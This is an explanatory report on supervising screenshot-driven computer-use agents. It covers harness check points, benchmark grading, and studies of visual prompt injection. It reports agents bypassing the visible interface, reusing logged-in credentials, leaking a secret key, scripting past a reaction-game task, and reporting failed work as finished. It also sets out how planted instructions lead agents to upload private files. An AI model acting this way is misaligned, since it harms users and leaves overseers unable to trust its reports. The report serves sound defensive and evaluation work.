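# Supervising computer-use agents that act on screenshots and graphical interfaces

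## What the agent does at each step, and where a check can go

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer through its graphical interface. It receives screenshots and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. Because it works through the same windows, menus and forms as a person, it can use almost any program without a purpose-built connection, but this also makes it awkward to supervise. When software pays a bill through a bank's programming interface, it sends a request with fields for the amount and the recipient, which a reviewer can read. An agent paying the same bill on the bank's website sends clicks and keystrokes, and the reviewer has to work out what each of them will do.

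The products date back to 22 October 2024, when Anthropic opened computer use to developers as a public beta. Its announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), described the feature as "at times cumbersome and error-prone". The new ability was narrow: the model could reliably give the coordinates of a point on a screenshot, which earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, an agent with its own browser, and merged it into ChatGPT that July, according to a note later added to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). Google first offered a separate computer-use model, which it announced in *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*. Anthropic had built the ability into a general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the start, and OpenAI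 and Google did the same with their models in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 sets new records on professional benchmarks* (2026), and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* calls it the company's first general-purpose model with native computer use. Google then built the tool into its main Flash model, as Quiros announced in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

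### The loop

Around the model sits a harness, the ordinary software that takes the screenshots, carries out the actions and can refuse to carry them out. One round of their exchange is a step. Google, in its developer documentation, divides the step into four parts:

1. The harness sends the model the user's task and a screenshot.
2. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click, a scroll or a keystroke.
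3. The harness executes the action in a browser or on a desktop.
4. The harness takes a new screenshot and sends it back, and the next step begins.

The loop ends when the model returns text without proposing another action, or when the harness reaches its limit on rounds. Google's sample code sets that limit at 5, the sample in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* at 10, and one from OpenAI at 20. Neither ending shows that the task succeeded. Anthropic warns that its model sometimes continues without checking whether an action worked.

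The model has no direct connection to the computer. It sends each proposed action as text to the harness, the operator's code that carries it out. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide, *Computer use*, describes the harness as "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". Nearly all possible supervision depends on the short interval between the harness receiving an action and carrying it out.

Some notation helps to keep the parts apart. Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of the field, write the loop as a single formula. With slightly different letters it reads

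$$a_t \sim \pi(I, o_t, h_t)$$

where $I$ is the user's instruction, $o_t$ the observation at step $t$ (usually a screenshot), $h_t$ the history of earlier observations and actions, $a_t$ the action, and $\pi$ the model. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution. The same instruction and the same screen can produce a different click on a second run, so a successful rehearsal doesn't license the supervisor to skip the checks afterwards. The full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task is its trajectory.

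The observation $o_t$ shows only the visible part of the screen at one moment. It leaves out anything further down the page or behind another window, as well as the bank's records. The history $h_t$ may also be incomplete, which is why Bai and colleagues refer to retained context. A screenshot takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens (the units of text or image in which vendors bill), and long runs accumulate many screenshots. Anthropic suggests, as a reasonable default, that the harness keep the last three and delete older ones every 25 turns. It advises against this on its newest models, where removing a screenshot invalidates the reasoning that came after it. The supervisor's log should keep whatever the harness deletes from the model's context. Google tells developers to record the prompts, the screenshots, the actions the model suggested, the safety responses and the actions the harness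 executed. The suggested and executed actions need separate entries because the harness may convert an action, block it or fail to perform it.

The action $a_t$ is also not always a single click. With Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools, the model can return several actions planned from one screenshot. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends that the model write a short program to operate the interface, so one call can contain loops and conditions. A reviewer can read the program before it runs, but its clicks may depend on what it finds while running. In that case, the runtime that executes the program has to apply the permission rules.

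### What a click record contains

Google's documentation gives a typical action record: a click with x 450, y 120 and the stated intent "Click the search box to type the destination." The two numbers are not pixels. Google's models place every point on a grid that runs from 0 to 1000 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen, and the harness converts them. On the screen in Google's sample code, 1440 pixels wide and 900 high, the conversion is

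$$x = \frac{450}{1000} \times 1440 = 648, \qquad y = \frac{120}{1000} \times 900 = 108.$$

The harness clicks at pixel (648, 108), counting from the top left corner.

Anthropic uses a different convention. Its models give coordinates in the pixels of the screenshot they received, so a harness that shrank the screenshot has to scale the coordinates back up. In Anthropic's sample code, a screen of 1512 by 982 pixels exceeds the limit of 1.15 million pixels, so the code shrinks the screenshot to 88 per cent of its width and height, or 1330 by 864. If the model then returns (648, 108), the harness should click at about (736, 123) on the real screen. A harness that skips the conversion clicks 88 pixels too far left and 15 too high, and near the right edge of the screen the error reaches about 180 pixels. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) lists this among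 the usual causes of clicks that miss in a consistent direction. Screenshots from Apple computers often have twice as many pixels per side as the screen has coordinates, which can also cause misplaced clicks. Anyone who reads a log of clicks needs to know which convention its coordinates use.

Even with the arithmetic right, the record doesn't identify a button. The same record, "Click at (648, 108)", can open a search box or delete a file, depending on what is at that point on the screen. Other actions contain even less information. In Anthropic's tool, a click may omit its coordinates, in which case it lands wherever the pointer already is. A typing action sends its text to whichever field has the keyboard focus, and Google's version has an optional setting that presses Enter afterwards, so one record can both fill in a form and submit it. A supervisor can only judge $a_t$ together with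 the screen it will act on.

The model's stated intent helps because the harness can test the click against it. If the model means to click a search box, the harness can check whether there is one under the chosen pixel. But the same model produces both the intent and the coordinates, so if it misreads the screen, both can be wrong in the same way. If it reads the screen correctly but misses by 30 pixels, the intent will describe a click that didn't happen.

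### Pixels, DOM and accessibility tree

A harness may have three sources for identifying what is under a pixel. It always has the screenshot. In a browser, there is also the DOM (Document Object Model), the browser's internal tree of everything on the page. The third source is the accessibility tree, a shorter description that lists controls by role and name, which browsers and operating systems maintain for screen readers and similar aids.

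Anthropic's *Browser use tool* illustrates the last of these. When the model asks to read a page, the harness returns lines such as "button 'Search'", each with a reference like ref_4, and the model can then click ref_4 instead of a coordinate. The harness keeps the table that links each reference to an element. This is a large gain for supervision, because a supervisor can now write rules about a button named Search. References also keep working after layout shifts that would make a coordinate wrong. They go stale when the page navigates or changes materially. Anthropic's servers cannot detect this, so the harness has to detect it and return an error.

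Bai and colleagues describe the structured sources as often incomplete, noisy or inconsistent with what the screen displays. The raw DOM can also be enormous, and the survey cites a web agent for which it reached 800,000 tokens. Size is much less of a problem for the accessibility tree. According to Anthropic, reading a typical page that way often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot. A harder problem is that the page's author writes the labels. A button labelled "Continue" in the tree can place an order when pressed, so a label from an untrusted site is a claim to weigh against other evidence.

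Some interfaces are available to the agent only as pixels. A remote desktop arrives as a stream of images, and the local machine has no data about the buttons they show. The same is true of embedded video and of interfaces that a web page draws on a canvas, a drawing area with no elements inside it. According to Anthropic, the tree also often has no useful entry for very long lists that load only a few rows at a time, or for frames that come from another website. Some native applications supply no accessibility information either. These are often the older or specialised systems that people want a computer-use agent for, because nothing else can operate them.

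Screenshots also miss things. A screenshot of a browser page doesn't include the window around it, so the harness has to supply the web address, and Google's sample code sends it with each new image. Anthropic notes that some drop-down menus belong to the operating system and may be open on the real screen but missing from the browser's screenshot, so the model seems to fail at a simple choice because it can't see the menu.

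### Navigation and commit actions

Most checks take time or money, and a mistake does much more harm in some actions than in others. A useful distinction is between navigation, which changes only what the screen shows, and commit actions, such as submitting, sending, saving, paying or deleting, which change something beyond the screen. The agent can close a menu it opened by mistake, but it may not be able to reverse a wrong payment.

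Vendors have put a check at roughly this point from the start. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a model trained to ask the user before finalising a task with "external side effects", such as placing an order or sending an email. In a sample instruction for a money transfer in Google's documentation, the agent goes to the payment page, enters the recipient and the amount, and stops before the final "Send". A person can then see the completed details and still abandon the transfer.

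The division is hard to apply because both kinds of action are recorded the same way, as a click at some coordinates or a press of Enter. Telling them apart requires knowing what the control is and how the application behaves. A "Next" button may turn a page on one site and place an order on another. In a document that saves automatically, each keystroke commits a small change. OpenAI also tells developers that typing sensitive data into a web form counts as transmitting it, as does visiting an address that contains such data. Both rules have a technical basis, since a page can read a field while someone is still typing, and a browser sends the address to the server when it requests the page. Typing in a form or opening an address can therefore look like preparation but disclose a bank account number before anyone presses Submit.

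A commit action also takes its content from earlier steps. Pressing "Send" sends whatever the agent typed, perhaps ten steps earlier or in a field that has since scrolled out of view, so the final screenshot may not be enough to judge the click.

### Where a check can go

Within one step there are seven places to put a check. The table follows the click at (648, 108) through them.

| Place | Question | What the check needs |
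|---|---|---|
| The incoming screenshot | Does the screen contain instructions planted to mislead the agent? | The image, before the model acts on it |
| The coordinates | Is the search box at (648, 108)? | Positions of controls, from the DOM, the accessibility tree or a second reading of the pixels |
| Just before dispatch | Is the search box still there? | A fresh look at the screen |
| The purpose of the action | Does opening the search box serve the user's task? | The instruction, the history and a critic, a model that judges proposed actions |
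| Fixed rules | May the agent click on this site at all? | The web address, the type of action and a list of what the operator allows |
| A person | Does someone approve? | A description that the person can understand, and the person's attention |
| After execution | Did the search box open? | The next screenshot or, for a commit action, the saved result |

Only the checks before execution can prevent a mistake. The last check can detect one afterward, which is enough for much navigation because the agent can go back and try again. A mistaken payment will already have gone through by then, but detecting it still matters for what the agent reports to the user and for any attempt to fix it.

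An example program from OpenAI combines several of these checks in a few lines of ordinary code. The agent has to open the pickup details on a fictional parcel page. A fixed rule makes the harness accept only screenshots and plain left clicks. The harness also gets from the browser the rectangle occupied by the "Show pickup details" control and refuses any click outside it. It repeats this test immediately before sending the click, because the page may have changed since the first test. When the run ends, the harness checks the page itself to see whether the details are open and raises an error if they are not, regardless of the model's answer.

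The program needs no second model or human reviewer, partly because the task permits exactly one click, which the programmer knew in advance, and partly because the browser supplies the control's rectangle. A remote desktop would not supply one, so the harness would have to find the control in the pixels, using the same kind of visual judgement that the check is meant to test.

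## What benchmarks show about failures and harm

In OpenAI's parcel example, the harness inspects the page at the end of the run, regardless of what the model answers. Most benchmarks for computer-use agents grade the same way. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a program that decides whether the agent succeeded, and the score is usually the share of tasks the agent passes. Scores have risen very fast since 2024. A supervisor can learn from them how often an agent completes its tasks, but much less about what else it did along the way or whether it admits a failure.

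### How OSWorld grades a task

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, built a test that most developers of these agents now use. It has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, such as a browser, an office suite, an email client and an image editor. Each task comes with a configuration file, and a run goes through four stages:

1. The harness starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer that it can reset, and puts it into the task's starting state.
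2. The agent receives the instruction and works until it stops or reaches the step limit.
3. The harness retrieves the relevant files and settings from the machine.
4. A script written for that task compares them with what the task demands.

Because a script checks the final state, an agent can't pass by claiming success, and it may take any route to the right result. But the script checks only what its author thought to include. An agent that edits a spreadsheet correctly and also deletes an unrelated file will pass unless somebody wrote a test for that file.

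Writing such scripts turned out to be harder than expected. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before releasing them. Users still found faults, and XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that about ten people spent about two months repairing more than 300 of them. Some faults involved websites. A speed-test site had removed the export function that one task depended on, and other sites blocked the agent as a robot. Other faults arose because the setup did not reliably produce the intended starting state. In one task the user wants a picture placed at the cursor, so the harness opens the document and presses the down key eight times before the agent starts. If the word processor is still loading, the cursor can end up in the wrong place, and the agent then faces a different task from the one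 the script will grade.

Other scripts rejected correct work. One task asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and a person could reasonably double-space the blank line between them or leave it alone. In another, the benchmark's designers had marked a change to a code editor's background as impossible, but agents managed it with an extension. The team mostly rewrote the scripts rather than the tasks, to keep old and new scores roughly comparable. Anyone who writes final-state checks for an agent at work can expect to repair them whenever someone redesigns a form, and to find that some of the reported failures are correct work.

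In 2024 the best model completed 12.24 per cent of the tasks, while people completed 72.36 per cent. By July 2025 CoAct-1, an agent that writes code as well as clicking, had reached 60.76 per cent. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results as of 7 August 2026, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, working from screenshots alone, at 86.0 per cent. A system that could also run code reached 90.2 per cent.

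Agents have passed the human figure of 72 per cent, but the comparison is inexact because XLANG Lab took that figure from the original study, which used the tasks before they were repaired. Scores also depend on the step limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9 per cent with 15 steps, 58.1 with 50 and 62.9 with 100. The vendors' sample programs stop after 5 to 20 rounds, so an agent run in a harness copied from one of them may do much worse than its leaderboard score.

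Most entries also rest on a single run. If the 369 tasks are a random sample of similar work, the standard error of an 86 per cent score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{369}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 5, at 83.4 per cent, is close enough that the gap says little about which model would do better on somebody else's tasks. The score is also an average over very different kinds of work. It isn't the probability that the agent will get a particular invoice right, which could be near 100 per cent or near zero.

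The best agents now score close to the maximum on short office tasks. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots, and a program graded the saved files item by item. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98 per cent. Five models, including Terra and Opus 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving.

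Misreading the screen accounted for between 48 and 100 per cent of the points lost by each of the seven models that the firm audited. Among the leading models, most of the losses came from two tasks in which the agent has to follow a drawn line. The failures also tended to repeat. For four of the models, 29 to 54 per cent of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt. Running the same agent twice and comparing the answers would therefore miss many of its errors, because both runs would contain the same wrong value.

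Artificial Analysis also ran the same tasks with code tools instead of the browser. The top models scored two to three points higher, and an attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $0.94, compared with $2.90 in the browser. When operators can choose between the two, code is cheaper and reviewers can read it.

### Longer workflows

Tasks that take only a few minutes leave out much of what goes wrong in real offices. *OSWorld 2.0*, published by XLANG Lab and collaborators in June 2026, contains 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original OSWorld tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls, compared with about 30 on the original tasks.

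In one workflow, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a PDF guide, operate an old reimbursement portal, match receipts in a mailbox with charges at a bank, and find personal details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can clear up, so the benchmark supplies a simulated user, a model that answers questions from a fixed set of facts. The mailbox, bank and portal run on the benchmark's own servers, so they don't change or block bots as public websites do.

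Passing or failing a whole workflow is a coarse measure, so each task has a list of checkpoints, 27.25 on average, which the grader applies to the final state. This gives two scores. Write $c_{ij} = 1$ if the final state of task $i$ satisfies checkpoint $j$ and $0$ if it doesn't, and let $w_{ij}$ be the weight of that checkpoint, with the weights in each task adding up to 1. Over $N$ tasks,

$$\text{partial} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,c_{ij}, \qquad \text{full} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\prod_{j} c_{ij}.$$

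The full score is a product that equals 1 only when every checkpoint passes. With equal weights, an expense claim that passes 26 of 27 checkpoints gets a partial score of 96 per cent and a full score of 0. The missed checkpoint might concern a formatting detail or the amount claimed. The partial score is therefore a fair measure of a model's progress but a poor guide to whether anyone can use its work unchecked. The research group Epoch AI charts full completion and keeps the partial score in its data file.

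Some later results come from *OSWorld 2.0*, the results page of Snorkel AI, a company that supported the project. Others come from Steel.dev's third-party tracker.

| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
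| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev |

Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) adds GPT-6 Astra, with a partial score of 72.6 per cent. These figures are hard to compare because Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with modified tasks and grading, and OpenAI ran Astra on a subset of the tasks. The two entries for Claude Opus 5 have the same settings but differ by 13 points, with no explanation. Neither full-completion figure corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 108. They would fit 43 of 97 and 33 of 105, so the two runs may not have covered the same tasks. The benchmark's designers warn that scores are comparable only within one release.

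In the higher Opus 5 entry, fully completed tasks contribute 44.3 points to the partial score. The other 55.7 per cent of tasks contribute the remaining 33.4 points, so an unfinished task earned about 60 per cent of its checkpoints on average. Such a run leaves a half-completed form or a report with some wrong figures, which a hurried reader could take for finished work. The full-completion and partial scores do not always rise together. On Snorkel AI's page, one entry for Opus 5 at "high" effort has 36.9 per cent full completion and 68.9 per cent partial, while an entry at the next higher setting has 33.3 and 73.1.

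### Where long runs go wrong

*OSWorld 2.0* analyzes failures by models from the first half of 2026, chiefly GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It reports that these models handled individual actions well but failed because they lost track of the task as a whole.

Lost constraints are one form of this. In a purchase-order task, the manager posts budget rules in a team chat. Messages that arrive while the agent is working make an exception for one item, and a later correction raises the hardware budget and changes the approved vendor. Agents stuck to the plan they made from the first messages. Opus 4.7 preserved the workbook's structure but missed the approval of one purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying XML and overwrote a protected row.

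Agents also guessed when they should have asked the user. In one visa application task, the financial certificate on file showed $12,000, but the programme cost $18,000. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the simulated user for a new certificate and checked it before submitting. Weaker agents submitted the incomplete application.

Verification was the third weak point. Agents read the rules and compared the bank charges before submitting the expense claim, but the saved claim could still have wrong fields or missing documents. Less than 7 per cent of the agents' activity went into detecting and repairing their own errors. All of these problems were worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24 per cent of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and neither it nor Opus 4.7 completed any that take over 163 minutes.

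A supervisor who reviews one step at a time can easily miss these failures, because an accurate click on "Submit" can still be wrong given a chat message from 200 steps earlier.

The claim that basic control of the interface is no longer the problem needs some qualification. In the same analysis, GPT-5.5 labelled the kinds of problem in each run, and people verified its labels. The analysis found at least one problem with reading or locating things on the screen in 22 of 108 runs by GPT-5.5 and in 50 of 108 by Opus 4.7. An agent can be accurate on nearly every click and still make such an error in a run of 300 actions.

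A final-state grader can't show where in a run the agent first went wrong, because it gives zero whether the agent fails at the first subgoal or the ninth. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. People labelled every step of a set of recorded runs, and the team used these labels, more than 67,000 in all, to select a model to grade further runs. As graded by that model, Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7 per cent of the tasks. It scored 83.4 per cent on OSWorld, but those tasks are different and shorter, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure what final-state grading misses.

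The step-by-step record is more useful than the total. In some runs where Opus 5 eventually completed everything, it spent more than 50 steps on actions unrelated to any subgoal. A grader that checks only the final state would give such a run full marks, but a supervisor would want to know what the agent did in those steps. Models also differ in how long they keep trying to do something impossible, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on an infeasible subgoal, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8. Long struggles matter because the evidence on harm below suggests that agents that get stuck tend to try more drastic methods.

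So far, this kind of review can be only partly automated. The best automated judge came close to human reviewers in recognising that a step had completed a subgoal, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 94.3 against their 97.6. It scored much lower than they did on whether a step had made any progress (74.7 against 94.1) and whether the subgoal was feasible (61.9 against 91.6).

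### Tasks that users bring

Users supply their own tasks in *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whereas researchers wrote or selected all of the tasks above. A user sets up a cloud desktop and types in a task, and two unnamed agents attempt it on identical machines. The user then watches recordings of both attempts, picks the better one and marks whether each was correct and safe. After filtering, the data contained 2,201 votes from 1,058 users on 12 agents.

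The votes feed a rating like those of chess players. If two agents have ratings $E_A$ and $E_B$, the model predicts that users will prefer A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}.$$

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rating, 1167, and OpenAI's Operator had 1064, so users would be expected to prefer Claude in about 64 per cent of contests between the two. The ratings reflect which recording users preferred, and both agents in a contest could have failed. Users marked no agent correct more than 52.3 per cent of the time.

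All 12 agents are now old, and current models would surely do better, but the changes in ranking are a more lasting result. CoAct-1, which led OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, was correct in 41.8 per cent of its attempts in the Arena, behind three agents that worked only through the screen, though it had just 110 votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second in the Arena but third on OSWorld, and third of four on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. When the team split 1,000 user tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's, the agents ranked differently in each group. An operator choosing between two agents with similar scores would do better to try both on a few dozen of its own tasks.

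The Arena also provides limited evidence of how well people judge safety from a recording. Three annotators independently labelled 100 runs. Their agreement was 0.78 for correctness and 0.68 for safety, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

### Harm and broken rules

None of the completion scores so far falls when an agent gets the right result by forbidden means. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, attached rules to the tasks to measure this. Their 375 tasks take place in three business applications: GitLab, which hosts code, the administration pages of an online shop, and SuiteCRM, which keeps customer records. The tasks carry 3,057 rules, about eight each, in six groups:

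- *Consent:* the agent asks before an irreversible operation, such as deleting a customer record.
- *Boundaries:* it stays within the pages and functions it may use.
- *Strict execution:* it doesn't improvise or invent data, such as a bank account number for an expense form.
- *Hierarchy:* the organisation's rules come before the user's wishes, and both come before the task. If the organisation requires private code repositories, the agent keeps a new one private even when the user asks for a public one.
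- *Robustness:* it protects sensitive data and ignores instructions planted in the page.
- *Error handling:* it reports a problem and stops, for example when a maintenance notice appears.

The main measure is completion under policy. Let $C_t = 1$ if the agent completes task $t$, and let $V_d^t$ be the number of violations in group $d$. Then, over $T$ tasks,

$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} C_t \,\mathbf{1}\!\left[\sum_{d} V_d^t = 0\right],$$

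where the bracket counts as 1 if the run broke no rule and 0 otherwise. An agent that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that completes every task and breaks a rule each time.

On average, three open agents completed 24.3 per cent of the tasks, and 15.0 per cent under policy, meaning without breaking a rule, so about 38 per cent of the completed tasks involved at least one broken rule. Completion under policy was 18.2 per cent with a single rule in force and 7.1 per cent with five or more. More rules give an agent more chances to break one, but tasks with many rules may also be harder, and the measure doesn't distinguish a failed task from a broken rule. It also ignores severity, so opening a forbidden page counts the same as deleting the wrong record. Rules broken during failed runs don't affect it. The risk ratio does include those violations, because it divides all the violations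 in each group by the number of rules in that group.

The agents in that study were weak by current standards, so their 38 per cent violation rate can't be used to estimate the rate for a current model. But an agent that completes more tasks doesn't necessarily break fewer rules. If 38 per cent of completed runs break a rule, an agent that completes 24.3 per cent of its tasks will produce about 9 such runs per 100 tasks. At 90 per cent completion, there would be about 34, and each would look like a success.

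For more recent models, the best evidence is the safety analysis in *OSWorld 2.0*, in which nobody attacked the agents or asked them for anything harmful. Some of the tasks included checks for side effects not counted in the completion score: leaked credentials, damaged documents, exhausted disk space, leftover processes and several kinds of loosened security settings. In one run, an agent pushed a project to GitLab as asked, but also published a secret key contained in one of the files. In another, the agent noticed that only about 398 megabytes of disk space remained, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk.

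The designers also checked all 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for methods that went around the visible interface. GPT-5.5 read hidden application state, such as data stored inside the browser, in 16 of its 108 runs, and Opus 4.7 did so in 14. GPT-5.5 bypassed the interface in 27 runs and Opus 4.7 in 45. Most of Opus 4.7's bypasses changed the system environment. Other cases involved force-quitting a program or reusing a logged-in session's credentials to act without the buttons. One agent repeatedly killed an office program and ignored its warnings about document recovery.

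The paper classes all of this as unsafe, which seems too broad. A company that gives an agent a terminal may be happy for it to change a setting there, and the count doesn't show how many of the cases did any damage. Even harmless cases matter for supervision because they can bypass screen-level checks. A check on which button is under the pointer has nothing to examine when the agent sends the request directly, and a rule that requires approval before a click on "Delete" doesn't apply to a command that deletes the file. An operator who relies on screen-level checks therefore has to restrict the agent's other tools or check them separately.

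Graders can also miss an agent bypassing the intended way of doing a task. One task was meant to test fast reactions by having the agent reach a certain score in the browser's dinosaur game. GPT-5.5 passed by injecting a script that read the game's pixels and pressed the keys. The designers give a simpler example, in which a task asks for the shortest walking route but the grading script checks only the places along the way, so a driving route can also pass.

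### Failures reported as successes

A success rate doesn't show whether the agent reports its failures, which can matter as much as the rate itself to the person receiving the work. In the office tasks, the instructions told each model to finish once it believed the work was complete. Artificial Analysis found 400 finished attempts that had lost points, and in 349 of them (87 per cent) the model reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Some of these attempts lost only a small part of their marks, perhaps for one misread value, but a reader of the final message can't see even a single wrong value in a spreadsheet. A prompt that asked for a list of doubts might have produced more warnings.

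*OSWorld 2.0* labels between 75 and 83 per cent of the runs by four models as stopping or declaring completion too early. This label covers both false reports of completion and runs where the agent stopped without sufficiently checking its result.

The effect on a supervisor's workload is easy to calculate. Let $s$ be the success rate and $u$ the share of failures that the agent reports as successes. If it reports all its real successes correctly, the chance that a reported success is false is

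$$\frac{(1-s)\,u}{s + (1-s)\,u}.$$

If an agent succeeds in 86 per cent of 1,000 runs and reports every failure ($u = 0$), a reviewer has to open only the 140 failed runs. With $u = 0.87$, about 122 failures are reported as successes. They make up roughly one in eight of the 982 reported successes, and the reviewer has to check all 982 to find them. The two rates come from different benchmarks, so this example does not forecast the results of any particular agent. The leaderboards for OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0 list $s$ but not $u$, so operators have to measure $u$ on their own tasks by comparing what the agent reports with what it saved.

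## Instructions planted on the screen

In nearly all the runs described so far, nobody was trying to mislead the agent. But an agent that reads public web pages, email or chat also reads what strangers have written there, and some of them will try to give it instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection, or visual prompt injection when the instructions reach the model through a screenshot. The user's request is harmless, and the agent may well complete it after sending one of the user's private files to a stranger.

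### Why the model follows the screen

The formula for the agent's next action, $a_t \sim \pi(I, o_t, h_t)$, has separate places for the user's instruction $I$ and the screenshot $o_t$, but the model keeps them apart much less cleanly because it converts both into tokens and computes the next action from all of them together. The message format labels which part came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train their models to give the user's words more weight, but this learned habit can fail. Within the screenshot, the site's own buttons and a stranger's comment are pixels in the same image, with no labels to show where each came from. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, lists this missing record of where each input came from among the design flaws of current agents.

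Much of an agent's work requires it to follow instructions on the screen, so it can't be barred from following them altogether. For example, a user who asks it to install a program as described in a forum post wants it to follow the post. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) builds its tests around requests like this. The attacker adds a step to the description, and the agent has to distinguish it from the legitimate steps around it.

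An agent is more likely to follow a planted instruction when it resembles the user's task. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on two kinds of task in a mailbox that contained a planted email. The model attempted the attacker's task in 97 per cent of cases when the user had asked for replies to emails, and in 17 per cent when the user had asked only for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an instruction to send one more looks plausible.

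Warning the model about planted instructions helps little, since the warning is one more piece of text in the same input. When Cao and colleagues added a warning to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), attacks worked less often for some combinations of model and platform and more often for others. When Liao and colleagues tried a similar warning on 50 high-risk tasks, about half of the attacks still worked.

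### Who controls which part of the screen

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and what they want. Jones and colleagues use a broad one, in which the attacker can influence anything the agent reads, including web pages, linked files, window layouts and other tools' error messages, but can't tamper with the model or the platform it runs on. The agent works in a session where the user is already logged in, so a click that the attacker induces has the user's full permissions.

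Many attackers control little of what appears on the screen. A stranger can comment on a forum post, send an email or buy an advertisement, but can't alter a bank's own buttons or see what the user has asked for. These attackers have to guess what people will want from a page, plant instructions that fit, and wait for an agent to visit. Attackers who run their own website control everything on it and can even change the page after the agent has looked at it, which requires a different check.

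A supervisor can check who could have written each thing the agent will read during a task. In the expense-claim workflow from *OSWorld 2.0*, the employer wrote the labels on the reimbursement portal, but anyone who knows the employee's address can send a message to the mailbox where the agent looks for receipts.

The attackers' aims fall under the usual categories of computer security. They may want to steal private files (confidentiality), change data or settings (integrity), or delete files and stop services (availability). A dishonest advertiser may just want the agent to click a particular button.

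### Text that anyone can read

The simplest way to plant an instruction is in plain, visible text. Cao and colleagues made working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a chat service and an email client, and planted instructions in 306 variants of them. They used pop-ups on the first three and messages on the other two. In about 72 per cent of the cases, the attacker's task requires access to the user's computer, for example to find a file and upload it. Three language models used the record of each run to classify whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it. The majority classification matched human labels 98 per cent of the time for attempts and 95 per cent for completion.

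The table gives the share of cases in which the agent completed the attacker's task.

| Platform | Carrier | Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use | Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | Six browser agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Pop-up | 4.4% | 31.7% | 73.7–100% |
| Booking.com | Pop-up | 12.2% | 36.7% | 75.4–98.3% |
| BBC News | Pop-up | 0% | 16.7% | 49.1–96.5% |
| Messenger | Chat message | 51.3% | 46.2% | 16.7–76.7% |
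| Email | Email | 44.9% | 37.2% | 30.0–50.0% |

Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates for computer use to Anthropic's defences, which the browser agents lacked. This explanation fits the results for pop-ups better than those for messages. As a browser agent, Sonnet 3.7 completed every attack on Amazon, but on Messenger it completed only 16.7 per cent, compared with 46.2 per cent with computer use. The two kinds of agent also faced different test cases, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

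Messages worked better than pop-ups as attacks on the two computer-use agents, so an agent that ignores a suspicious pop-up can still follow instructions in an email. Sonnet 3.5 recognised the attack in about two thirds of cases on Booking.com and BBC News, but on email both models recognised it in less than 16 per cent of cases.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a person watching the screen would easily spot these attacks. Their threat model assumes that the user has handed over the task and isn't watching. A text filter can also read the words, but it has to distinguish instructions aimed at the agent from ordinary page text such as "enter your card number to continue", which is much the same judgement that the agent got wrong.

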